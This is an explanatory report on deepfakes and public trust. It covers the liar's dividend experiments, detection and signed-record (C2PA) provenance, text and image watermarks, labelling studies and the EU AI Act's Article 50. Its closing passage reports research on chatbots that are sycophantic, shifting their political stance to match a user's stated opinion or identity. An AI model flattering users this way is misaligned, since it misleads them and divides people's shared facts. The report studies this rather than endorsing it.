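Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings give people more reason to speak truthfully about public events. Most of what people know about these events comes from what others tell them, and they can rely on it partly because a speaker who misleads them risks a reputation as a liar or a fool. Sometimes a recording corrects a false account directly. President Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, then had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and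 he resigned within weeks. Far more often no recording surfaces, but people speak more carefully because one might.

Suppose a politician would gain 15 points of support from a lie, but there is a 20% chance that a recording exists that exposes it, and the politician would lose 100 points if everyone believed that recording. If 98% of the public would believe it, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.98 × 100 = 19.6 points, which is more than the lie would gain. If only 53% would believe it, the expected loss falls to 10.6 points, and the politician can expect to benefit from lying. Rini considers this gradual loss of restraint more serious than any single deception. It would make people's word less reliable even about events that nobody filmed or faked.

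She expects the change to come through a series of public disputes in which a politician calls a damaging tape a deepfake, experts disagree about it on television, and opinion splits along party lines. After enough of these, people would trust a recording only as much as they trust whoever made it, as they do with a painting.

Rini considers the objection that Photoshop has been available for decades without such a collapse. She replies that video with sound feels more like reality than photographs do, so losing confidence in it would matter more. She adds that machine learning lets a forger respond to doubts. A sceptic could once ask for a second recording and treat it as strong support for the first, but software can now produce one on demand.

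### A century and a half of faked photographs

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that people who watch the news have always depended on camera operators, editors and publishers to follow rules about what they may alter, and not just on cameras to copy what is in front of them. He compares this to reading a thermometer, which requires trusting the strangers who designed, tested and maintained it. Deepfakes break the rules for recordings, as do misleading cuts and old clips with new captions. He therefore agrees with Fallis that deepfakes will make recordings somewhat less reliable, and disagrees with Rini, who expects them to turn recordings into a different kind of evidence.

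Fakes raised doubts about photographs long before generative AI. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of customers with ghosts, the New York World asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert sold scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, which he had made by pasting the heads of real people onto photographs of actors. Film-makers used toy boats to show naval battles of the Spanish-American War of 1898. That same year, a photography editor wrote that "everybody" faked.

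According to the historian Andie Tucher, whose work Habgood-Coote draws on, American news photographers earned trust by publicly committing to accuracy and using "faker" as an insult for colleagues who manipulated pictures. Photographs were as easy to manipulate as before, but a news photographer who did so now risked their reputation. The change was slow. Reporters were turning against invented details by the late 1890s, but one New York newspaper still printed composite pictures of scandals in the 1920s.

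Habgood-Coote wrote that convincing deepfakes required large sets of images, technical knowledge and considerable computing power, and cited a clumsy fake of President Zelensky from 2022. That part of his case is out of date, because someone can now make a realistic scene with a short written request. His argument about rules does not depend on how hard faking is, but it applies best to people with a career to protect. People who post anonymously have no such reason to be careful. A newspaper that checks every video before publication could bring the chance of a fake in the bribe example back towards 0.1%. Signed recordings and labels are a technical attempt to give viewers similar assurance.

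He also doubts that recordings are the only check on what people say. Several independent accounts can correct one another, as they did before cameras existed. This helps less with a conversation between two people, such as Nixon's with his aide, where the only other witness may have a strong reason to lie.

### Calling genuine footage fake

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) introduced the term "liar's dividend" for what a politician gains by calling genuine footage fake. They argue that this gain grows as the public learns what the technology can do, so campaigns that warn people about deepfakes could help liars. In terms of Bayes' rule, the politician tries to persuade voters that the chance of a fake is closer to 5% than to 0.1%.

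The best-known case of people dismissing genuine footage comes from Gabon. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in 2018 and disappeared from public view for months. When a video of him appeared late that year, some of his opponents said it was a deepfake, and some thought he was dead. Rini thinks the video was probably genuine, since Bongo later reappeared, but says the accusation contributed to a failed coup. The opponents may have sincerely believed what they said, and they weren't trying to escape blame for anything in the video. Mubarak Ardol's denial in Sudan, which few commenters accepted, is a clearer attempt to benefit from the liar's dividend.

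Politicians dismissed damaging images and recordings as fake before deepfakes were widely known. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes how Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 by saying he had seen fake photographs. That year Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called tapes of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. An increase in such denials today would not prove that AI had made them more effective.

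Failed denials are also common. In 2018 a reporter released a recording to support her accusation that Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, had sexually harassed her. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he only ever heard his own voice through his body. He soon had to resign. Cases like these show that people try such denials and that some fail, but not how much support a denial usually saves.

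### Scandals in text and on video

Schiff and colleagues measured that in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real scandal involving one of four former politicians from a video or its transcript. Some then read a response the researchers had written for the politician, while others saw no response. One version appealed to uncertainty, suggesting that people can hardly know what is true any more. Another blamed the politician's opponents and called on supporters to rally. The table shows how much each version raised support for the politician compared with no response, in standard deviations.

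| Scandal and response | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, appeal to uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text, blame on opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video, appeal to uncertainty | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video, blame on opponents | Not significant | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among people who saw the politician falsely claim that the story was misinformation, the figure was 32% to 34%. People could also choose a neutral answer, so the drop doesn't mean that support rose by the same amount. When the politician blamed opponents, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and also by 0.17 in the opposing party.

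Calling a genuine video fake mostly did not help politicians. The one exception, in the second experiment, has several possible explanations. The share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in November 2022, which may have made the defence more believable. But Schiff and colleagues also ran the second experiment just after an election, when party loyalty may have been stronger, and recruited people through a different company. The politician's response also differed between formats. He had to claim that a video was a deepfake, but only that a text story was false.

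The support politicians gain by calling a written report of a scandal misinformation may have little to do with AI. In a separate experiment, calling the story misinformation worked better than apologising and at least as well as a plain denial. If a plain denial works nearly as well, politicians could get much of this gain long before deepfakes. The misinformation claims also did not consistently make people doubt the scandal, so some participants may have accepted that it happened and used the denial as an excuse to keep supporting the politician. In another test, a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

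*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found a clear liar's dividend for video in a smaller experiment. The 182 people in its German sample saw genuine footage of an American state politician slurring their speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read an apology, and half read a false statement that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians in the study scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

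An apology admits the offence, so it may have lowered the ratings. Because no group read no response at all, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the lie helping and how much from the apology hurting. Schiff and colleagues compared their claims about video with no response, which may be why they mostly found no effect. Grohmann and colleagues suggest another reason, that many participants in the earlier study had already seen the videos and so found them harder to doubt. Participants in Grohmann and colleagues' own study did not know the politicians and could never vote for them.

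The deepfake claim raised people's belief that the video was fake by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. This accounted for only about a sixth of the claim's advantage in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). Many viewers were unsure even after reading an apology in which the politician admitted everything. They gave one of the two videos an average rating of 4.09, where 4 meant "undecided".

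### Warnings and belief in all news

Neither project found that one false denial reduced general trust in the media. Hearing about fakes repeatedly could still reduce it, but surveys cannot easily show whether this has happened, because trust was already falling before image generators came into wide use. Chesney and Citron cite an annual survey by the communications firm Edelman, whose index of Americans' trust in institutions fell by nine points between 2017 and 2018. They connect the distrust of that period with politicians' attacks on the press. In a 2019 survey that Schiff and colleagues cite, 89% of Americans said they came across made-up news at least sometimes, and 90% said that altered pictures and videos caused confusion. Any further decline since 2022 could have the same causes as the earlier one, so researchers need experiments to isolate the effect of AI.

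Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested how a warning about AI disinformation affects belief in real and fake news. In November 2023 they randomly divided 897 Canadians into three groups. The first watched a two-minute video about making disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, which showed a fake report that a court had convicted Vladimir Putin of war crimes. The second watched a video of the same tools producing a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The third saw no video. Everyone then looked at four genuine and four AI-generated news items, each with a headline and a picture, and said whether each event had happened.

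Tulin and colleagues wanted to separate two changes that a warning might cause. It might improve truth discrimination, meaning people's ability to tell true items from false ones. Or it might produce general scepticism, in which people reject more of everything. Their measure of truth discrimination is

d′ = z(share of genuine items judged genuine) − z(share of false items judged genuine)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who cannot tell the two kinds apart scores zero. The average was 0.15, which corresponds to about 53% correct answers for a person with no leaning either way. The researchers had used a trial run to avoid items that were too easy or too hard, so the low score does not mean that people are this bad at judging ordinary news.

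The warning about disinformation raised by 16% the odds that people would call an item fake, so someone who would otherwise call half the items fake would call 54% fake. The warning affected genuine and false items alike, and people got no better at telling them apart. Many viewers said that the video had frightened them or that they no longer knew what to believe.

When most news is true, rejecting more of everything means wrongly rejecting many true items. If a feed contains 980 true items and 20 false ones, and people reject four percentage points more of each, they wrongly dismiss about 39 more true items and catch fewer than one more false item. Tulin and colleagues cite a review by Pfänder and Altay, which found that people are already better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

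The evidence for this shift is modest. A separate index of people's leaning towards "fake" did not differ significantly between the groups. The video about art had no significant effect compared with no video, but its effect also did not differ significantly from that of the disinformation video. The experiment therefore can't establish that the threatening message mattered more than the demonstration of what AI can do. Neither video taught people how to spot a fake. A lesson that did might work better, although detection tips become less useful as generators improve.

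### A newspaper's test on its own readers

People who doubt the news may read less of it or look for a source they can trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, studied this choice with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, where one of the researchers works. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two short, randomly assigned quizzes. About 94% of these readers were subscribers.

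In one quiz, readers saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. They got 28% right, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The other quiz showed real news pictures and asked which country each was taken in. Readers got 88% right.

The AI quiz raised concern about disinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in every news source and platform in the survey, from the Süddeutsche Zeitung and public television to TikTok. Trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by only 0.019 points, from an average of about 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

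Reports of the experiment give two figures for the fall in trust, both small. The abstract of a working paper with the same title (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.1 standard deviations, while their slides from July 2026 give 0.05. The two figures may describe different measures. Dividing the fall in trust in each source by the standard deviation for that source gives between 0.04 and 0.07, but the same calculation for the average of all six sources gives 0.09, because an average varies less from person to person than a single rating does.

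Readers trusted the newspaper slightly less but used it more. The researchers could link survey answers to records from the newspaper's website for about 6,000 participants. In the three days after the AI quiz, participants' daily visits were 2.5% higher than those of people who took the other quiz, or about one extra visit per reader every nine days. The increase came from heavy readers and faded within weeks. After five months, the share still subscribing was 1.1 percentage points higher, which means about a third fewer had cancelled.

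The 1.1-point difference in subscriptions amounts to only about 35 cancellations, with about 3,000 subscribers in each group, and the uncertainty range is about 0.3 to 2.1 points. Readers were no more willing to pay a higher price after the AI quiz. A follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust, so a single quiz probably did not change attitudes for long.

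A difficult quiz might change people's behavior whatever its subject. Campante and colleagues tested this by comparing readers who found the geography quiz hard with those who found it easy, and saw no difference in visits or cancellations. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because perceived difficulty was not randomly assigned.

The experiment tested awareness of fakes rather than exposure to them. Readers learned, in a game run by a newspaper they trusted, that they could not recognise AI pictures. Nobody deceived them about a real event, and the newspaper did not publish a fake by mistake. Either event could lower trust much more, and a mistake by the newspaper would damage the source worried readers might otherwise turn to.

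### How a less trusted source can gain readers

Campante and colleagues use a simple model to explain how readers can trust an outlet less but visit it more. In the model, readers want accurate reports, and each outlet's reports contain some error, measured as a variance. Generative AI increases this variance by Δ, but a trustworthy outlet can check its material and limit the increase to αΔ, where α lies between 0 and 1. Its reports still become less reliable, so readers are right to trust them less. But other outlets' reports deteriorate more, so readers who want accurate news have more reason to choose the trustworthy outlet.

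Suppose a newspaper's reports have an error variance of 1 and a social media feed's have 4. A reader who combines two independent estimates in the most accurate way weights each in inverse proportion to its variance, so the newspaper gets 4/(1 + 4), or 80%. If AI then adds 4 to the feed's variance, raising it to 8, the newspaper's new weight depends on how much of the added error it keeps out of its own reports.

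| Share of the added error that gets past the newspaper (α) | Newspaper's variance | Its weight with the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.4 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 73% |

In every row the newspaper is less accurate than it was, but it gains influence only if it stops more than three quarters of the added error. A newspaper that stops half of the added error loses influence, although it still does better than the feed. The model therefore predicts rising demand only for outlets that are trustworthy enough.

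In a version of the model where outlets choose how much to spend on checking, the better outlets spend more as misinformation grows, and can then charge higher prices. Campante and colleagues estimate that the extra subscriptions were worth €456,000 a year to the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Fear of fakes might therefore help fund checking, at least at newspapers with paying readers.

The results do not extend to people who trust no outlet. They may assume that every source lets through all of the added errors, in which case no source becomes relatively more attractive. Almost all the participants already paid for the newspaper and rated their trust in it near the top of the scale. The newspaper has since run a larger trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025), with about 150,000 subscribers. One group received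 an article on spotting deepfake videos with a quiz, another an ordinary article, and a third no email. This design can separate the effect of learning about deepfakes from the effect of an email that brings people to the site, but it also includes only existing subscribers.

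## Proving that content is genuine instead of detecting fakes

An editor who receives a video of a flood can examine it for signs of forgery or ask for proof of where it came from. A forger can make any number of fake videos, and someone has to examine each one, but only a limited number of people filmed the real flood. If their phones attached a proof of origin that software could check with almost no effort, certifying those recordings might take less work than catching all the fakes. How much this would help depends on how well people and software can already spot a fake.

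### How often people and software are right

People may do no better than chance at telling realistic AI pictures from photographs. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults a real news article with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched picture from OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. Of those who saw the photograph without a credit, 47.2% later said it was AI-generated, as did 45.8% of those who saw the AI picture without a label. So 52.8% of the first group and 45.8% of the second were right, an average of 49%.

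These participants did not know in advance that they should look for fakes, but even readers who knew this when they took the Süddeutsche Zeitung's quiz did hardly better than guessing. Almost nobody in Deezer's survey could tell AI music from human music, and more than half of the people who watched Wegmann and colleagues' unaltered video either thought it had been altered or did not know whether it had.

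Detection software looks for traces that generators leave in a file, such as odd patterns in an image's noise or lip movements that do not quite match the sound. It learns these traces from examples, so it works best on fakes that resemble those examples. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set of fakes shared online in 2024, freely available detectors scored 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Generators have changed a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to how well current detectors handle current fakes.

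Loth and colleagues surveyed 21 specialists, who rated the effectiveness of detection tools at about 3.4 out of 7, the lowest of five remedies, and preferred records of origin. These ratings are opinions rather than measurements of how well the tools work. Loth and colleagues also note that developers often test their tools on fixed collections of files, so a claim of 99% accuracy may not hold after a generator's next update.

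### Why an accurate detector raises so many false alarms

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of fake videos and 95% of genuine ones, which is better than the accuracy of many tools on unfamiliar files. If a platform runs it on 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, it catches 95 of the fakes but also wrongly flags 5%, or 495, of the 9,900 genuine videos. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are correct.

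If half of the 10,000 videos are fake, the same detector correctly flags 4,750 and wrongly flags 250, so 95% of its alarms are correct. In general, if p is the share of fakes, s the share of fakes that the detector catches and f the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

To make 95% of alarms correct when 1% of videos are fake, the platform would need a detector that wrongly flags only about one genuine video in 2,000. A second detector would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only 25 of the 495 false ones, raising the share of correct alarms to 78%. In practice, both detectors may well misclassify the same blurred or heavily compressed files.

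The detector is more useful for ruling out fakes than for identifying them. When 1% of videos are fake, only 5 of the 9,410 it passes are fakes, but a platform that removed every video it flagged would delete about five genuine videos for every fake. Its flags are more often correct in groups where fakes are more common, such as videos that viewers have already reported.

### How a signed record works

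The main technical standard for proof of origin is C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a C2PA credential as a small, cryptographically signed note in a file's metadata, the data stored alongside the picture or sound. For a photograph of the river at Trishuli Bazaar, the process would run as follows:

1. The camera records the scene and notes details such as the time, the device and, if the photographer allows it, the location.
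2. The camera's software calculates a hash, a number of fixed length that depends on all the data in the picture. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.
3. The camera puts the hash and the details into a record, known as a manifest, and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone who has the private key can create it. A certificate links the public key to the camera's maker.
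4. If the photographer crops the picture, the editing program adds a second manifest. This one lists the crop, refers back to the first manifest and contains a hash of the new file. The program signs it with its own key.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the latest manifest, checks the signatures and looks for the certificates' issuers on a list of trusted organisations. It then displays the picture's history.

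If the hashes differ, the viewer learns that someone changed the file after the last signature, but not what they changed. Checking takes a fraction of a second and does not become harder as generators improve, because it does not depend on how realistic a fake looks.

A signed record can also expose genuine footage with a false caption, which a detector of AI content would correctly classify as real. For example, a video said to show the Nepal flood actually showed a 2021 mudslide in Atami, Japan. A signed original would have carried the date, and reversing the clip would have changed its hash, so it would no longer have matched the signed record.

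### Where the record breaks

The person who reversed the Atami clip could simply have deleted the record. Records are also often lost by accident. Mondaq notes that metadata can be lost when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file. A signed photograph then looks exactly like one that was never signed. A generator or camera can add a watermark to the picture itself, which software can use to find a stored copy of the record, but someone has to maintain that store.

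The signature is also only as trustworthy as the key and the device. A thief who extracts a camera's private key can sign any picture, and a software fault can have the same effect. In 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. A photographer soon discovered that the camera's multiple-exposure function could produce a signed picture from an unsigned one. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates, which also invalidated the proof attached to honest users' pictures.

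Even a perfectly secure camera can sign a misleading picture. If someone photographs a screen that shows a fake flood, the signature is still valid, because the light from the screen did reach the camera's sensor. A distance measurement stored with the picture could reveal that the camera was pointed at a flat surface, but it would not expose a scene staged with actors, such as Appert's pictures of the Paris Commune.

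Most genuine recordings have no signed record, because the people who made them used older devices or apps that do not support signing. Some witnesses may also prefer to remove the record. C2PA does not require photographers to give their names, but a time, a place and a device can be enough to identify someone filming soldiers in Sudan.

The more genuine items have a record, the more suspicious a viewer should be of an item without one. This example uses the same 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, and assumes that no fake carries a valid camera signature.

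| Share of genuine videos with a record | Genuine videos without one | Share of videos without a record that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,910 | 1.1% |
| 90% | 990 | 9.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% |

Even when 90% of genuine videos carry a record, a video without one is about ten times as likely to be genuine as fake. Certification therefore helps the people who use it long before a missing record becomes a good reason to reject a video. A news agency can benefit as soon as its photographers and clients adopt the system, but a court or a voter who receives an anonymous clip gains little.

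### Origin is not truth

A valid record shows where a file came from and what signed software did to it, but not whether its content is accurate. If the Kathmandu Post had signed its first report of the flood, readers could have confirmed that the newspaper wrote it, but the report would still have put the avalanche on the wrong side of the border.

A record of origin helps people judge whether content is true mainly by showing who is responsible for it. If a newspaper signs its pictures, a forger cannot easily pass off a fake as the newspaper's work, and the newspaper cannot easily deny a picture it signed. Readers still have to decide whether they trust the newspaper, so a signature gives little help to people who trust no news organisation.

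Records can still strengthen evidence. In the earlier example of a minister and a bribe, the video's value as evidence depended on how likely a convincing fake was. A secure signature from a camera makes some kinds of fake much harder to produce, and so lowers that probability. It helps less when people could have staged the scene in front of the camera.

### Watermarks in pictures and text

Unlike camera signatures, which mark genuine recordings, watermarks mark the output of AI generators. An image watermark is a pattern of tiny changes that software can detect but viewers cannot see. OpenAI's checking tool used one to identify the fake "before" and "after" pictures of Trishuli Bazaar. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive when a platform strips the metadata.

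A text watermark uses the model's choice of words, since text has no pixels to alter. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A model normally uses a random number to choose between such words. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine that number instead. The choice still looks random to the reader, but someone with the key can test whether the words fit the pattern. Claude's version builds on SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

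A simplified version shows why length matters. Suppose the key assigns every possible next word a 0 or a 1 at random. When two words are equally good, the model picks one with a 1 if it can, which it can three times out of four. In text by a person, about half of the words carry a 1. If a share f of the n words in a passage were free choices of this kind, the number of 1s exceeds the number expected in human text by

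z = f × √n / 2

standard deviations. In a passage of 200 words with a free choice at every word, z is 7.1, which would practically never happen by chance. If only half of the words are free choices, z is 3.5, a score that about one human text in 5,000 would reach. If a tenth are, z is 0.7, and about a quarter of human texts would score at least as high. At that rate, a passage would need 6,400 words to reach a z of 4.

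Factual writing often leaves a model little choice of words. Anthropic points out that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so there is no choice for a watermark to influence. Similarly, a model that repeats Nepal's official death toll can use only one number, while a model that invents a toll can pick from many. Watermarks may therefore be somewhat easier to detect in invented stories than in accurate summaries, although most sentences in both allow some choice of words.

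Some critics worried that watermarks would make AI writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). She said the drafters had discussed a threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many social media posts are shorter than that.

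Anthropic also says that light editing will probably leave some of the watermark in place, while replacing every word will remove it. A positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, because the test cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Claude's translations also carry the watermark. If Claude translated a flood survivor's true account into English, the test could identify it as AI-assisted, and someone could misuse that result to discredit the survivor.

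### Generators that leave no mark

The larger problem is that each test finds only marks made with its own key. Anthropic's test cannot recognise text from another company's model, so the absence of a Claude watermark does not show whether another model wrote the text. Companies have started to share systems. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners on SynthID, Google's watermarking technology.

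People can also download many image and text models and run them on their own computers. If separate software adds the watermark, they can leave that software out. Developers can instead train a model to produce marked output directly, but users can retrain it or use an older model without a watermark.

Deceivers have a much stronger reason than ordinary users to avoid watermarks. Suppose 95% of all synthetic pictures come from generators that add a watermark, but only 40% of the deceptive ones do. A test that finds every watermark would then catch 95% of synthetic pictures but miss 60% of the deceptive ones. Watermarks should work best against careless deceivers, like whoever posted the pictures of Trishuli Bazaar, and least well against organised campaigns that plan ahead.

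### What labels do to belief

A mark that only software can read affects belief once a platform or publisher turns it into a visible label. Adena and colleagues tested such labels with participants who read an article about protests in California from The Conversation, a British news site written by academics, and could then ask for its weekly newsletter. Some saw a label under the article's picture, either crediting the agency for a photograph or saying that DALL·E had made the image.

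| Picture with the article | Said it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph without a credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph with the agency's credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI picture without a label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI picture with a label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The label identified the picture as AI-generated, but barely half of the people who saw it said afterwards that the picture was AI-generated. They had spent more than a minute and a half on the page, so they had not skipped the article, but many must have overlooked or forgotten the small line of text. Neither the label nor the AI picture had a significant effect on demand for the newsletter. The experiment was large enough to rule out average changes of more than about eight percentage points, but it could have missed smaller ones.

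People's beliefs about whether the picture was AI-generated mattered more than whether it actually was. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the picture was a real photograph. They also considered the site less accurate and trustworthy.

Adena and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for using AI, and report that an AI picture raised demand by about ten points among people who misjudged its origin. But people who misjudged the AI picture thought it was real, while people who misjudged the photograph thought it was AI-generated, so the ten-point difference reflects the two groups' beliefs rather than any appeal of the AI picture itself. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, and people who already distrusted the site may have been more likely to suspect its pictures.

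To deal with this, Adena and colleagues used the random assignment of labels to estimate the effect of a label changing someone's belief. The estimated effect on the site's perceived quality was negative and statistically significant, but the estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to be useful. The method assumes the label affects opinions only through beliefs about the picture. At least one participant took the label to mean that the whole article was AI-written, which suggests the assumption does not fully hold.

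Labels can also make people distrust true content. Adena and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which people were more sceptical of headlines labelled "AI-generated", even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Readers assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely by itself. Publishers who label honestly may also lose their audience's attention. Uuk quotes Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, from Politico, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated.

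Items without a label can gain undeserved credibility. If 100 of 10,000 videos are fake and a platform labels 80 of them, only 0.2% of the unlabelled videos are fake, down from 1%. Viewers can reasonably trust the unlabelled videos slightly more, but that trust also helps deceivers whose fakes the platform missed. Pennycook and colleagues observed this effect with fact-checkers' warnings in 2020. When no headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share about 30% of the false ones. When some false headlines carried one, they were willing to share 16% of those and 36% of the false headlines without a warning. An AI label means something different from a warning that content is false, so the size of the effect could differ.

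Finally, a viewer can accept a warning and still be influenced by a fake. The manipulated video of Nancy Pelosi damaged her reputation even among viewers who realised that it was fake. In a study by Clark and Lewandowsky, a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing affected judgements of guilt even among people who had received a warning and believed that warning. People can use a label to disregard a clip as evidence, but the label does not supply another account of what happened, and the false one may be all they remember.

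### How far adoption has gone

Camera makers have adopted signed records slowly. Leica released the first camera with built-in C2PA signing in 2023, and in 2025 Google's Pixel 10 phones began signing photographs from their standard camera app. Other camera makers and photo-editing programs support C2PA, but people keep their devices for years, so unsigned pictures will be normal for a long time.

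The law has recently done more than voluntary effort to get AI generators to mark their output. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 mark their output from the first day. The company applies its text watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark by region, so a European law also affects readers elsewhere.

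By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking and labelling AI content, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The code calls for several layers of marking because no single technique is currently enough, the law firm Slaughter and May explains. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, the layers are digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, with an optional registry of fingerprints or logs. IPTC says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for metadata, although the code does not name it.

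Platforms are the weakest part of this chain. TikTok introduced labels for AI content in 2023 and Meta began labelling it more widely in 2024, but a label depends on the platform finding a mark or the user admitting they used AI. A platform that strips metadata from uploaded files also removes the camera's signature.

### What EU law requires

The rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who has to do what, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

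Companies that offer generative systems, called providers, must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and must provide a way to detect the mark. The marking must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems, as far as is technically feasible. Organisations and professionals who use these systems, called deployers, must visibly disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The law firm William Fry stresses that deployers cannot rely on the provider's invisible mark to meet their own duty.

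The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output. New systems had to comply from August, and the regulation did not delay deployers' duty to label deepfakes. Marking has not been compulsory for older systems long enough to judge its effect.

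Breaking the rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

If someone in the EU made the fake pictures of Trishuli Bazaar today, the company behind the generator would have to mark them. A news site that published them would have to label them as deepfakes, because the Act's definition covers places and events as well as people. But a private person who posted them on Facebook would not have to label them, because the guidelines exempt individuals who share deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. Article 50 would not require Facebook to preserve the generator's mark either, though the European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to do so.

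Article 50 also leaves a gap for open-source software. A company that offers a complete open-source image generator must mark its output, but a developer who releases only the underlying model has no such duty. The European Commission encourages these developers to build in marking anyway, but someone can still download a model without it and make a fake image of a flood that carries no sign of its origin.

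## Whether people still share a common set of facts

A signed record can show where a video came from, but it settles a dispute only among people who accept the record. People can be wrong about many details and still share enough facts to argue productively, and they can also agree completely on something false.

### Two towns with the same score

In two hypothetical towns, Alder and Birch, everyone answers the same ten yes-or-no questions about a flood. Each town has two political camps of equal size. In Alder, everyone gets the same seven questions right and the other three wrong. In Birch, both camps get the same four questions right, and each camp also gets three right that the other gets wrong.

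| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement between the camps | 100% | 40% |
| Questions that at least half the town gets right | 7 | 10 |

The average score doesn't show the difference between Alder and Birch. Birch will have more trouble planning its repairs, because its camps dispute six of the ten facts. But for each question, somebody in Birch knows the answer, so the camps could correct each other if they trusted each other's evidence. Everyone in Alder makes the same three errors, so nobody there has reason to suspect them.

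Suppose everyone in both towns believes a chatbot that gets eight of the ten questions right. Both towns reach 80% accuracy and full agreement, but nobody in Birch now knows the answers to two questions that at least half the town used to get right. If each camp in Birch instead used a chatbot that repeated its existing beliefs, the town would stay as divided as before.

### A separate reality for each person

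Ferrara expects AI to divide people because it can produce sets of fakes that support one another. Such a "synthetic reality" has four layers: false content, invented people with consistent histories, conversations with those people, and institutions whose procedures rely on evidence that used to be hard to forge. Someone who suspected Nepal's government of hiding the cause of the flood could receive a forged geological survey, then try to check it by discussing it for weeks with an invented geologist and reading comments from invented neighbours.

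Tailoring also makes corrections less efficient. If 1,000 people have seen the same false story, a correction that reaches 100 of them reaches 100 people who need it. If they have instead seen 50 unrelated false stories, with 20 people seeing each one, a correction of one story that reaches 100 of them at random will reach only about two who saw it.

Ferrara presents this as a long-term danger, not as the current situation. A forger would have to block contrary evidence from colleagues, relatives and television. In the large British experiment, tailoring arguments to individuals made them only slightly more persuasive.

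### Chatbots that agree with their users

Even if no one forged content, a chatbot could divide people by telling each user what they wanted to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separately tested the effects of a user stating an opinion and stating only an identity, from which the model had to infer the opinion. Either could shift the model's political stance, but together they shifted it by less than the sum of their separate effects.

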